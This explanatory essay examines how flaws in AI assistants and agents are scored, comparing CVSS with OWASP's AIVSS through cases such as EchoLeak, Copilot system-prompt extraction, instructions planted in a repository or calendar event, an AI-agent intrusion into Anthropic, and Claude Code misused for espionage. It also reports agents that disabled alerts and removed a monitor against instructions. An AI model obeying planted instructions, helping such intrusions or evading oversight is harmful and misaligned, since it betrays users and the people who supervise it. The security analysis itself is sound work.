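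A company that fixes critical flaws within days and high ones within a month would normally treat a 9.3 and a 7.5 very differently. With EchoLeak, the difference mostly affected how alarming the news sounded. Microsoft rated its own product's flaw more severely than the public database did, contrary to the usual suspicion that vendors play down their flaws. It had already fixed the flaw, so a high score did it less harm than it would have done a vendor still working on a patch. NIST no longer routinely adds a second score, so readers of a similar report would now probably see only the vendor's, unless somebody emailed the agency to request another.

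### What the metrics leave out

None of the eight metrics measures how often an attack works. Suppose one hidden instruction fools an assistant every time and another fools it once in 50 tries. Both can be rated "low" complexity, because that metric concerns conditions outside the attacker's control and has only two values. If the attacker can send 100 emails containing the second instruction, each with an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 87%, so giving both instructions the same rating is fairly reasonable. If the attacker gets only one try at a particular executive, the first instruction is 50 times as dangerous as the second.

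The base score also doesn't depend on which tools a customer has given the agent. One company might let an assistant read a shared calendar, while another lets the same product read contracts, send email and approve payments. The same hidden instruction could do far more damage at the second company. Version 4.0 of CVSS helps a little, because it rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. But a vendor who publishes one score has to guess what customers have connected. Customers can adjust the score for their own setup, but they need to know what their agents can reach, and many probably don't.

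The metrics also require an attacker. The *AI Security Incident Tracker*, kept by the security vendor PointGuard AI, includes a case from autumn 2026 in which AI agents turned off alerts and removed a monitor despite instructions. The entry mentions no attacker, so a scorer would have no attacker's distance or privileges to rate. PointGuard gave the incident a 6 on its own scale.

### Incidents without a number, and numbers without a score

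EchoLeak got a CVE number because Microsoft treated it as a vulnerability in a named product. Many other incidents involving agents are harder to fit into the CVE catalogue. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of the ten most serious web security risks, publishes regular round-ups of attacks on AI systems. One of these, OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), covers major incidents from 1 January to 11 April 2026 and is not meant to be exhaustive. The project's round-up for July to September gives CVE references only "where available".

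These round-ups can't show what share of agent incidents gets a CVE number, because the editors choose which cases to include. The April to June edition has only six cases. The share is probably higher in a selection of major cases than in a complete list, since a CVE entry makes an incident easier to find and describe.

Two entries from October 2026 in PointGuard's tracker show why an incident might not get a number. In one, thieves took customers' access keys for AI services from a web console run by OpenCode, a coding tool, and ran up charges on the customers' accounts. About 1.4% of the console's users had keys exposed, and some were charged more than $1,000 overnight. The keys were stolen from a company's website, so customers had no program of their own to update. In the other, a researcher hid instructions in a public code repository. ChatGPT followed them and planted a file in a private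 repository, and the file sent out a test secret. OpenAI closed the report as out of scope.

As in EchoLeak, the assistant in the second case followed instructions in a stranger's text and leaked secret information. Microsoft assigned EchoLeak a CVE number and a score of 9.3, while OpenAI didn't accept the report of the ChatGPT attack, which PointGuard scored 5.6. The details differ, and the ChatGPT attack may have been less serious, but the maker's view of what counts as a vulnerability clearly had a large effect. A count of CVE entries therefore partly measures how willing companies are to classify such problems as vulnerabilities.

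A flaw with a CVE number may still have no official score. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) lists three groups of vulnerabilities that NIST staff fully analyze under rules in place since April 2026: those attackers are known to be exploiting, those in software the federal government uses, and those in "critical software" as defined under a 2021 executive order. NIST files everything else as "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment."

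NIST's announcement doesn't mention AI, so AI tools get no special treatment. A flaw in Copilot would probably qualify, because federal agencies use Microsoft's office software. A flaw in a new coding agent popular with start-ups might not, unless somebody had already exploited it. If the agent's maker supplied no score, the national database wouldn't list one either.

NIST is struggling with the volume of vulnerabilities reported to it. It analysed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and received almost a third more submissions in the first three months of 2026 than in the same period a year before. It argues that the flaws it sets aside generally pose less risk to the system as a whole, but admits that its criteria may miss some serious ones. Setting flaws aside this way is sensible for obscure software but works less well for AI agents, which can spread through many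 companies within months, before any attack is known and before a government agency has bought them.

### OWASP's formula for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to include what CVSS leaves out. When OWASP unveiled a draft in November 2025, it expected to publish version 1.0 in 2026, according to AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It was still the current version in July, according to Westcott's *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (2026).

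AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent's abilities make ordinary flaws more dangerous. OWASP gives the example of a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a simple reporting tool, but it could be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, understand the contents and email them to a competitor.

The assessor scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The imaginary office assistant from earlier, which reads a company's mail and edits its files, gets a total of 7.0 in the table below.

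| Factor | What earns the full point | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It acts on important systems without human approval | 1 |
| Tools | It holds broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary language directly controls its actions | 1 |
| Context | It bases decisions on wide information about its surroundings | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies a lot, with weak limits | 1 |
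| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | It keeps memories between sessions | 1 |
| Identity | It can take on different roles and permissions | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | It works with many other agents | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | It can change its own tools or code | 0 |

The assessor also chooses a threat multiplier: 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The score then takes two steps:

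Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

Score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

Suppose the assistant has a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0, a researcher has demonstrated an attack, and partial defences are in place. The flaw is 4 points short of the maximum, so the uplift is 4 × 0.7 × 0.97, or about 2.7. Adding this to 6.0 and multiplying by 0.83 gives 7.2, and a medium flaw has become a high one. Westcott uses the same numbers. Changing one or two of the inputs gives quite different results:

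| Case | CVSS | Factor total | Threat | Mitigation | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 6.0 | 7.0 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 7.2 (high) |
| Same flaw, no agent abilities | 6.0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 5.0 (medium) |
| Same flaw, no known attack | 6.0 | 7.0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 6.1 (medium) |
| Severe flaw in the same assistant | 9.3 | 7.0 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 8.1 (high) |
| Worst possible flaw, strong defences | 10.0 | Any | Any | 0.67 | 6.7 (medium) |

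Publishing a demonstration raises the first flaw's score from 6.1 to 7.2, which is fair because it makes the flaw easier to exploit. OWASP sets the threat multiplier to 0.97 by default because attacks on agents are often plain sentences that need no programming, and because attackers can use AI to turn a description into a working attack.

### Problems with the arithmetic

The strangest result is in the fourth row, where a flaw that starts at 9.3 ends up at 8.1, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score the "risk floor" to which the agent's abilities add. The score falls because the mitigation factor shrinks the whole sum, including the CVSS part. With the office assistant's factors and partial defences, every flaw that starts above about 7.7 ends up with a lower score. With strong defences, that threshold drops to about 5.8.

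An AIVSS score lower than the CVSS base score can be reasonable. The CVSS base score describes a flaw before anyone has defended against it, while AIVSS describes a particular agent with its defences in place, and defences that work reduce the danger. But an agent with partial defences can score at most 8.3, so no flaw in it can be rated critical, even one that attackers are already using to take over the machine.

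OWASP's definition of "partial" makes this worse because it includes defences that are incomplete, hard to enforce or "not validated against realistic misuse". A vendor could lower a score from 10.0 to 8.3 by adding an untested filter. OWASP does tell assessors to assume weak defences unless they can demonstrate effective ones, which conflicts with that definition. It also says the 0.67 is provisional and that it will adjust the value as organisations report how well their defences work. It would be safer not to reduce the score for a defence until somebody has tested it.

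All ten of OWASP's own examples assume weak or absent defences, so they don't reveal the problem. They do show AIVSS scores bunching together at the top. The CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, with three critical, three high, three medium and one low, while the AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven critical and three high. OWASP advises readers to treat scores within the same severity band as equivalent, so a security team with those ten flaws would have seven tied as most urgent under AIVSS, compared with three under plain CVSS.

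Technical severity also has surprisingly little effect on the final score. For the office assistant, one point of CVSS changes it by about 0.27. If AIVSS accepted EchoLeak's two scores, Microsoft's 9.3 would become 8.1 and the database's 7.5 would become 7.6. The gap would shrink from 1.8 points to 0.5, but only because the formula gives little weight to technical severity, the part the two scorers disagreed about. Most of the result would depend on the ten factors, which require at least as much judgement as CVSS does.

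AIVSS requires a score under CVSS version 4.0 and rules out version 3.1, but both of EchoLeak's scores use 3.1. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity agency last changed in August 2025, lists the version 4.0 score as "pending analysis", so an assessor would have to work one out before using AIVSS.

Some factors overlap with the CVSS score they are meant to add to. OWASP tells assessors to rate damage to other systems by what the agent can reach through its tools and its links to other agents. In its first example, the agent's connection to internal development tools raises the CVSS score to 9.4. The same connection then gets the maximum score on the factors for tools and multi-agent work. The effect is small there because 9.4 is already close to the maximum of 10, but the overlap could push a medium-severity flaw into a higher band.

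The non-determinism factor doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds either. An agent gets the full point if its behaviour varies a lot, so an agent that is compromised by an attack once in 50 tries can score higher than one that is compromised every time. Unpredictable behaviour is harder to test and defend against, which is a reason to count it, but assessors still have nowhere to enter the success rate.

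### Calculating with ranks

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws but don't measure how far apart they are, just as places in a race don't show the gaps between runners. It tells users not to average the scores because the result would be meaningless. Yet its formula subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the difference, which makes sense only if the differences between scores are meaningful.

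This can change the order in which a team repairs flaws. Suppose flaw A has a CVSS score of 4.0 in an agent whose factors total 6.0, and flaw B has a score of 7.0 in an agent whose factors total 3.0. With both multipliers at 1, A gets an AIVSS score of 7.6 and B gets 7.9, so the team repairs B first. If the designers of CVSS had labelled B's level of severity 6.0 instead of 7.0, B would still rank above A on their scale. But B's AIVSS score would drop to 7.2, and the team would repair A first, even though neither flaw had changed.

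Severity bands only partly solve this problem, though OWASP would probably point to its advice to use them and ignore the decimals. That advice helps with scores such as 9.4 and 9.7, which fall in the same band. But the same doubtful arithmetic decides which band a flaw falls in, and OWASP says that the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 is meaningful because it crosses from medium to high. CVSS version 3.1 has a similar weakness because it multiplies numbers that its designers assigned to words such as "low" and "high", and AIVSS adds a second set of such numbers.

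Some alternatives avoid the calculation. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, an online tool, uses sorting and grouping "rather than arithmetic operations", because CVSS scores are ranked labels. Users can mark each of the ten factors as present, absent or unsure. OWASP is also developing a version of SSVC, the decision-tree method that CISA used for EchoLeak, for use alongside AIVSS. A decision tree loses some detail, but a security manager can see which answer made a flaw urgent and dispute it.

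Even with a perfect formula, keeping scores current would take a lot of work. OWASP wants a new assessment whenever a change might alter the system's risk. Westcott counted 555 stable releases of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, between January and mid-July 2026. If only 3% made a relevant change, a company would have to rescore each vulnerability at least 15 times in about six months. Customers may also know too little about how the agent works to fill in the factors, while the developer doesn't know what each customer has connected it to. Westcott's employer, Spektion, sells a product that monitors how software behaves, so it benefits if scoring looks impractical. However, anyone can check the release counts.

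The list of factors may be more useful than the score. In OWASP's last example, an attacker slowly changes the goals of an online assistant so that it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1 and an AIVSS score of 7.1, and the higher score looks exaggerated for an assistant with no relevant tools. But OWASP sensibly recommends responding to such cases by restricting the agent's freedom, memory and tools instead of concentrating on the single flaw. That advice would also suit EchoLeak. Microsoft's fix stopped the reported attack, but a customer who limited what Copilot could read would expose less data in the next one.

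### Behaviour with no CVSS score

AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, which some harmful behaviour doesn't have. In principle it needs only a CVSS vector, not the published CVE entry that Westcott says it needs. OWASP invented vectors for all ten of its examples, including one in which a programming error leaves gaps in several agents' logs. That example has no attacker, so OWASP rated the privileges of an ordinary user whose actions go unrecorded. An assessor can stretch the metrics to cover such a case, but two assessors would probably choose different ratings.

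Jailbreaks are even harder to score with CVSS. If a chatbot gives someone instructions for making a weapon, a scorer would have to enter "none" for confidentiality, integrity and availability, which makes the score 0 however dangerous the instructions are.

Putting that 0 into AIVSS doesn't produce a useful score, because the result describes the agent and not what it did. For an agent with the office assistant's factors, a demonstrated attack and no defences, the score is 10 × 0.7 × 0.97, or 6.8. That agent gets the same 6.8 for every behaviour with a CVSS score of 0, whether it invents a deadline or helps a stranger make a weapon.

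*CVSS is Built for Code, Not AI Agents*, an article by the security company Checkmarx, recommends CVSS for flaws in an agent's code and AIVSS for risks from its behaviour. This division would be sensible if AIVSS could rate behaviour separately, but in version 0.8 every score begins with CVSS. OWASP could fix this by adding a direct rating of the harm, including how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it.

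Scales designed for jailbreaks start with the harm. Anthropic's draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, for example, includes a rating for how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities. Unlike CVSS, that rating can distinguish a jailbreak that produces only what a beginner could find with a web search from one that helps an unskilled person carry out a serious attack. The first would rate low even if it worked every time, and the second would rate high even though the model itself suffers no damage.

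That scale wouldn't suit EchoLeak, where the attacker wanted the victim's data rather than hacking advice. The scale also depends on a judgement about what attackers could already do. This changes as public tools improve, so a rating from early 2026 might be too high by the end of the year. A company that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in the result, as do finders who score their own reports.

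PointGuard's tracker rates incidents of all kinds on one numerical scale. It gave 7.1 to the theft of OpenCode keys, which cost customers money. It gave 6 to the agents that disobeyed by turning off alerts, and 5.6 to the ChatGPT leak, which a researcher demonstrated with a test secret. A single list helps a manager decide what to read first, but it combines different kinds of problems. A developer deciding whether to keep those agents running might reasonably worry more about their disobedience than about the theft, even though the theft scored higher.

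## Reports that companies reject or dispute

A company can also decline to score a report because it says the report doesn't describe a vulnerability. Microsoft did this around the beginning of 2026, when cybersecurity engineer John Russell described four ways to make its Copilot assistant misbehave. Microsoft disputed that these were vulnerabilities but did not dispute his account of what Copilot had done.

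### Russell's four findings

Two of the findings involved the system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives its assistant before a conversation starts. Russell got Copilot to reveal this prompt both through his own messages and through instructions planted in other material it read. He also bypassed a restriction on file uploads and ran commands inside Copilot's sandbox, an isolated space for running code. TecnetOne, a vendor, reported on its blog that Microsoft dismissed the findings because they didn't meet its official criteria. HackingPassion, a hacking blog, quotes Microsoft as telling Russell that the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

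Software companies often judge security reports by asking whether the attacker crossed a security boundary, a line that separates people or programs with different permissions. An employee crosses one if she opens a colleague's payslip, but not if she finds an unexpected way to open her own. Applying the test means working out who gained access to what, and whether the system should have stopped them.

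By that test, Microsoft had a fair case on most of the findings. A user who runs commands in a sandbox crosses a boundary only by escaping the sandbox or reaching another customer's data. The upload trick only put a file into Russell's own session. Microsoft may prefer to keep its system prompt private, but the prompt shouldn't contain anything that would hurt people if it leaked. A developer who stores a password there has made a separate mistake.

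The planted instructions are harder to dismiss. If Copilot follows instructions in a document, the document's writer is using the reader's assistant without permission. Russell's demonstration did little damage because it only exposed the system prompt, but EchoLeak also started with planted instructions, and it let an outsider take a company's data. If Microsoft judges reports only by the damage demonstrated, it will reject the harmless version and may hear about the harmful one too late. However, every assistant that reads documents probably has this weakness to some degree. If each harmless example counted as a new vulnerability, Microsoft could receive thousands of reports about a problem it already knows about.

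Microsoft did fix a more damaging attack on Copilot in January. Varonis Threat Labs had found that a single link could hijack a session in the personal version of Copilot and let an attacker extract data, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). HackingPassion lists the user's location, recently opened files and past conversations among the data at risk. An outsider could read someone else's information, which clearly crosses a boundary, so Microsoft's decisions are at least consistent. However, this way of judging reports rewards researchers for carrying an attack far enough to cause real damage, while bounty rules usually require them to stop well before that.

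Russell also tried his methods on Anthropic's Claude, which refused all of them, according to HackingPassion. If that is right, it is some evidence, though not strong, against any claim that every language model must behave as Copilot did. A model that refuses a request may comply with a rewording, and a refusal to run commands may reflect a choice about what the product offers rather than better security. The comparison became less clear on 7 January, when Microsoft turned on Claude models by default in Copilot for most business customers. Whether Copilot has one of these weaknesses may now depend on which model is answering.

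### What "not a vulnerability" can mean

A company that rejects a report may mean that the product works as designed, that the user is responsible, that the behaviour is a known limit of language models, or that its bounty programme doesn't pay for such reports. Companies often don't explain which they mean, and a researcher can easily take a rejection as a claim that the behaviour is harmless.

"Works as designed" can be a good reason for a company to do nothing, but only if the risk falls solely on the person who chooses to take it. If Russell deletes everything in his own sandbox, nobody else loses anything and Microsoft has nothing to fix. The reply is much weaker when the design puts other people at risk, because the design itself may be a bad choice.

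Microsoft put the responsibility on users in the Windows NT dispute of 1997. This is fair if users know about the danger and can reasonably avoid it. The company may then leave the code unchanged, but it still has to warn users and should make the safer setting the default.

When a flaw comes from a known limit of language models, the developer has reason not to promise a complete fix but should still act, because attackers know about the limit too. Even if nobody can reliably stop a model from obeying planted text, the developer can restrict what the model can do when it obeys, for example by requiring a person's approval before an assistant sends files outside the company.

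Whether a report qualifies for payment has little to do with how dangerous the flaw is. A bounty programme has a limited budget and staff, and may exclude a whole category of problems because they are too common or too hard to grade. OpenAI closed the report about ChatGPT planting a file in a private code repository because it was out of scope, which doesn't show that the behaviour was safe. A company can refuse to pay for a report and still pass it to its engineers, and it would help to tell the researcher when it does.

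### A calendar event with a score of 10

LayerX, a browser security company, published a report on 9 February 2026 about Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that let Claude work with other programs and services from a person's computer. The extensions use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. LayerX found that Claude could follow instructions a stranger had put in a calendar event and run the stranger's code on the user's computer. This could happen if the user asked Claude to check the calendar and deal with what it found.

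LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* gives the flaw a CVSS score of 10. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that it affected 50 extensions. LayerX wrote that Anthropic had decided not to fix the flaw "at this time". BeyondMachines, a security news site, reported that Anthropic considered the behaviour a result of MCP's intended autonomy and interoperability.

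Anyone can calculate a CVSS score, and a finder has to make the same debatable choices as a vendor. Monachus Solutions (2026) published an advisory with a vector that produces a score of 10. The vector is based on the assumptions that nobody besides the attacker has to take part, that the damage spreads beyond the faulty system, and that the attacker can read, change and disrupt everything.

The assumption that the attack needs no user interaction is doubtful. LayerX called the attack "zero-click", but the victim has to ask Claude to act on the calendar, which is more than EchoLeak required. Counting that request as user interaction lowers the score to 9.6.

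The scope is also open to argument. TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware* reports that the extensions run without a sandbox and with full system privileges. An attacker who controls one already has the user's full powers, so a scorer could decide that there was no further boundary to cross and mark the scope "unchanged". The missing sandbox is therefore the best argument for a lower score, even though it makes the attack more dangerous in practice. With both changes the score falls to 8.8, which is high but not critical.

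None of these numbers measures how many people were in danger. LayerX's figure of more than 10,000 users probably overstates how many were exposed, because the attack needed a particular combination of tools and a loosely worded request. If one in 20 of those users had the right combination, about 500 people were at risk.

LayerX had a commercial reason to emphasise the larger numbers, but Anthropic could have published its own assessment. When Microsoft accepted EchoLeak as a vulnerability, it gave the flaw a severity score that others could compare with theirs. A company that rejects a report usually publishes no score, so journalists can only print the finder's.

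### Who should bear the risk of a combination

A calendar connector that reads events and an extension that runs programs at its owner's request are each useful and fairly safe alone. The danger arises when an AI agent uses both, because the agent may treat a stranger's text as an instruction. LayerX complained of "trust boundary violations", and Monachus Solutions explained that nothing separated read-only connectors from local programs with high privileges.

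Anthropic's decision makes more sense under a different threat model, meaning a developer's assumptions about which attackers and attacks a product must withstand. Someone who installs a program normally accepts that it can use their computer. If the user also tells Claude to act without asking, Claude is using powers the user gave it. But the user chose to trust Anthropic and the makers of the extensions, not whoever sent the calendar invitation.

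Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai and used to be a director of AI at Meta, agreed that the problem was real. He thought it had more to do with how Anthropic had built its product, and that criticizing Anthropic for declining to fix it missed the point. "You can't fix autonomous agents being able to chain actions together," he said in an article reposted on longform.social, because that is what they are for. He recommended "proper deployment controls", meaning limits on what an agent may do in a particular workplace.

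An assistant that could never act on a calendar event would be much less useful, but Anthropic could allow most chains of actions and still require approval when text from outside leads to running a program. People who got too many of these requests would learn to click "yes" without reading, so it makes sense to reserve them for the most dangerous steps. Ben Alta's deployment controls also need somebody to set them up. A large company has administrators who can forbid risky combinations, but a freelancer mostly relies on the default settings.

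Developers of individual extensions can't do much about dangerous combinations. Fifty extensions can form 1,225 different pairs, and a developer usually doesn't know what else a customer has installed. Users know what they have installed, but they would have to understand prompt injection to see the danger. Anthropic designed the program that all the extensions work through, so it is better placed to notice dangerous combinations. It seems fair for Anthropic to bear most of the risk under the default settings. Users can reasonably take on more of it if they see a clear warning and turn off a protection anyway. When LayerX published its report, Anthropic had not released a patch or given a date for one.

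This argument doesn't make Anthropic responsible for every product that uses its standard. In November, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported that the security firm Alt Security had found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built around MCP. Its researchers got past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services and found that flaws in AI tools could expose private computer networks. They didn't report any breach of Anthropic's own systems. Unlike in the LayerX case, other companies had written the faulty software and could repair it. The headline named only Anthropic, which had gone public a few days earlier.

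If many companies keep making the same mistake with MCP, the standard may be encouraging it, in which case Anthropic should change the standard or its instructions. The number of flaws alone doesn't show that the standard is at fault, because any widely used standard will end up in some badly written software. Alt Security said that the five vulnerabilities it had made public had fixes, while many it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have made the companies hurry, or Alt Security may have published those five because their fixes were ready.

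### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up that develops AI-driven cybersecurity for military uses, told Anthropic that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems through vulnerabilities in third-party business software. The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, in which the start-up said the agents had taken less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and workplace messages on Slack, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*.

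Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These held business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached Claude users' conversations, its source code or its model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the models.

These accounts are more compatible than they sound. Human resources systems often hold salaries and job offers, and Anthropic didn't mention those or the Slack messages in its denial, as Yildirim reports it. Cathedral's wording is also weaker than it first appears, because someone can find a path to a set of messages without reading them all.

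Anthropic said that Cathedral had previously spent several days trying and failing to break into its software directly. That is consistent with the 12-hour figure if Cathedral started counting when its agents turned to the third-party programs. The 12-hour figure is relevant to a company that uses similar business software, but the earlier failures also matter to someone comparing Anthropic's defences with those of another laboratory.

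Anthropic also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk, according to an October report by eSecurity Planet. Anthropic has a good case judging by what the agents reached, since it kept its models and its users' conversations safe. Cathedral could reply that a hostile intruder would have kept going. Internal messages sometimes contain passwords, and a criminal who knows employees' names, jobs and salaries can impersonate a colleague more convincingly. A responsible tester stops before finding out how much damage an intruder could do, so the worst possible outcome is a matter of judgement. The Post reported that an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration feared Chinese hackers could abuse similar weaknesses.

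Anthropic also accused Cathedral, which did the work under Anthropic's bug bounty, of violating the programme's terms by failing to disclose the full extent of its activity. Cathedral said it had followed research standards, eSecurity Planet reported. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want a full account, because without one it would struggle to work out whose data the researchers had seen or to distinguish their traces from those of a real intruder.

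If Cathedral did break the rules, Anthropic could fairly refuse to pay it or exclude it from the programme, but the weakness would be just as serious. The use of third-party software isn't a reason to ignore it either, even though another company has to write the patch. Anthropic chose the software and decided what to store in it, and the customers whose contact details it held had no say. Until the patch is ready, Anthropic can limit which records each program holds and which other systems the program can reach.

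Both companies had reasons to describe the intrusion in ways that suited them. Cathedral, whose founders had worked for the US government's now-defunct Department of Government Efficiency, had raised $160 million and sells the kind of expertise that its report made look necessary. The report called the result "a wake-up call for every company in America". One founder, Gavin Kliger, was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer and had reportedly been involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic was less than a month from selling shares to the public, and a serious breach would have been bad news for investors. Its confirmation that outsiders had entered its systems is therefore the most reliable part of either account. Its assurances about what they didn't reach need evidence as much as Cathedral's warnings do.

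## Two claims about AI-run attacks in 2025

Cathedral could describe how its AI agents got into Anthropic's systems because it had sent them. The victim of a real attack usually finds a stolen password or a locked disk, and neither shows whether the intruder used AI. Even so, two widely reported claims in 2025 gave percentages for AI's role in attacks. MIT Sloan, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, withdrew the first after security researchers ridiculed it. Anthropic corrected one detail of the second and left the rest unchanged.

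In both cases, promoters and critics tended to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that attackers used AI, that the AI acted largely alone, and that it made new attacks possible.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers used AI | The AI company's records, or an AI hacking tool that investigators trace to the attack | The same group once used a chatbot for something |
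| The AI acted largely alone | Timed records of both the model's actions and people's instructions | A speed no typist could match, since ordinary scripts are fast too |
| AI made new attacks possible | An attack that similar groups couldn't have managed, or afforded, without it | A large number of familiar attacks |

### How 80% of ransomware became "AI-driven"

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues dated 10 April 2025, attributed 2,272 of a total of 2,811 ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" gangs. Its subtitle was "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven".

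The 2,272 attacks are all those by eight gangs that the researchers had labelled as AI users. LockBit accounted for 815 and RansomHub for 548. This method would count all of a gang's attacks as AI-driven even if the gang had used a chatbot only once, to polish a ransom note.

The researchers gave no test for deciding which gangs deserved the label, and they cited one source for each. For four gangs, which together account for three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks, the source was an advisory about the gang from the US agency CISA. Only two of the eight cited titles mention AI. One is a forecast that the gang Akira was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is poor evidence about what Akira did in 2024.

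The total of 2,811 is just as doubtful. A later table in the paper lists the "top 10 AI associated" ransomware gangs, which are the same eight plus Play (340 attacks in 2024) and Medusa (199). The ten figures for 2024 add up to exactly 2,811, so the 80.83% seems to be the eight gangs' share of attacks by these ten, leaving out every other gang. If Play and Medusa also used AI, as the table's heading implies, the same method gives 100%. The table also doesn't support the paper's claim of a "dramatic surge", because the ten gangs' attacks rose by only about 2% between 2023 and 2024.

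The paper treats some examples of automation as AI. These include WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 programs that copied themselves from computer to computer by following fixed instructions. The paper also cites gangs that chose valuable files first or adjusted the ransom to the victim's income, which people can do without AI.

### The objections and the withdrawal

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He objected that it gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major gang was using AI, and said that one of its examples, the malware family Emotet, had not existed for many years.

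Marcus Hutchins, the malware analyst who stopped WannaCry in 2017, criticized the paper's method. By his reading, it counted a gang as using AI if the gang was known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", and the researchers never explained how they had established even that. He added that several of the gangs had stopped operating before 2023, one before the first GPT model came out. This weakens the paper's examples more than its percentage, because all eight gangs in the count were active in 2024.

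Both critics also said, from their own tracking, that many of these gangs did not use AI. That is hard to know, because an analyst who studies a gang's malware and servers can see what it attacks with, but not whether a member asked a chatbot to translate an email. Still, the burden of proof was on the figure's publishers, who had given readers no way to check it.

Two of the four authors, Vidit Baxi and Sharavanan Raajah, were a co-founder and a threat researcher at Safe Security, a cyber risk management company. The title page discloses both jobs. But the paper also recommends using AI to quantify cyber risk, and cites a post on Safe Security's website about how the company was transforming that field. Hutchins saw the case as part of a growing trend of technology companies disguising marketing as academic research.

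With MIT's name attached, the 80% figure spread through the trade press and lost its qualifications. It would probably have met more suspicion in a company press release. The body of the paper used the wording "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", which describes the gangs, not the attacks. By September, Sivesind (2025) was telling readers in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered the attacks themselves and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". The researchers had encouraged this reading by stating in their own summary that AI "drives" 80% of attacks.

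After the criticism, MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Michael Siegel, the lead author, told reporters that its main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare now. Those points may all be true, but the paper doesn't measure AI use in any year, so it can't show an increase, and its subtitle presented AI use as already measured. MIT Sloan also removed references to the paper from its article on the subject, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. In May 2026 the editor's note on that article still described the paper as being updated.

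### Claude and about 30 targets

Anthropic made the second claim on 13 November, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Two months earlier, the company had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It concluded with "high confidence" that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using the agent to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. According to Anthropic, AI had performed 80–90% of the campaign, and people had stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per intrusion.

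In a longer report under the same title, Anthropic described how the human attackers and Claude divided the work. The attackers chose the targets, misled Claude about their purpose, and built a system that gave it one technical task after another. Claude mapped networks, tested weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. The attackers decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use the stolen passwords to go further, and which data to keep.

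The claim that Claude took part is well supported. Anthropic runs the model and keeps records of what customers ask it to do, which is the best evidence anyone could have. The evidence for the ransomware figure is far weaker, because nobody had seen the gangs use AI in the attacks being counted. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic's reading of its records, but the company had little reason to invent a case in which spies misused its own product.

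The evidence that Claude worked largely alone is weaker. The shorter announcement puts AI's share at 80–90% of "the campaign", while the full report puts it at 80–90% of the "tactical" work, which excludes choosing the targets and presumably building the system. Anthropic based the estimate on the operation's pace, number of requests and patterns of activity, but didn't explain what it had counted.

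The human share of the work depends heavily on how it is measured. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The person therefore did between about 1% and 14% of the work by time, although people made all of the decisions to go ahead with a break-in. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who hears only "80–90%" will probably imagine something closer to an AI that picks its own victims.

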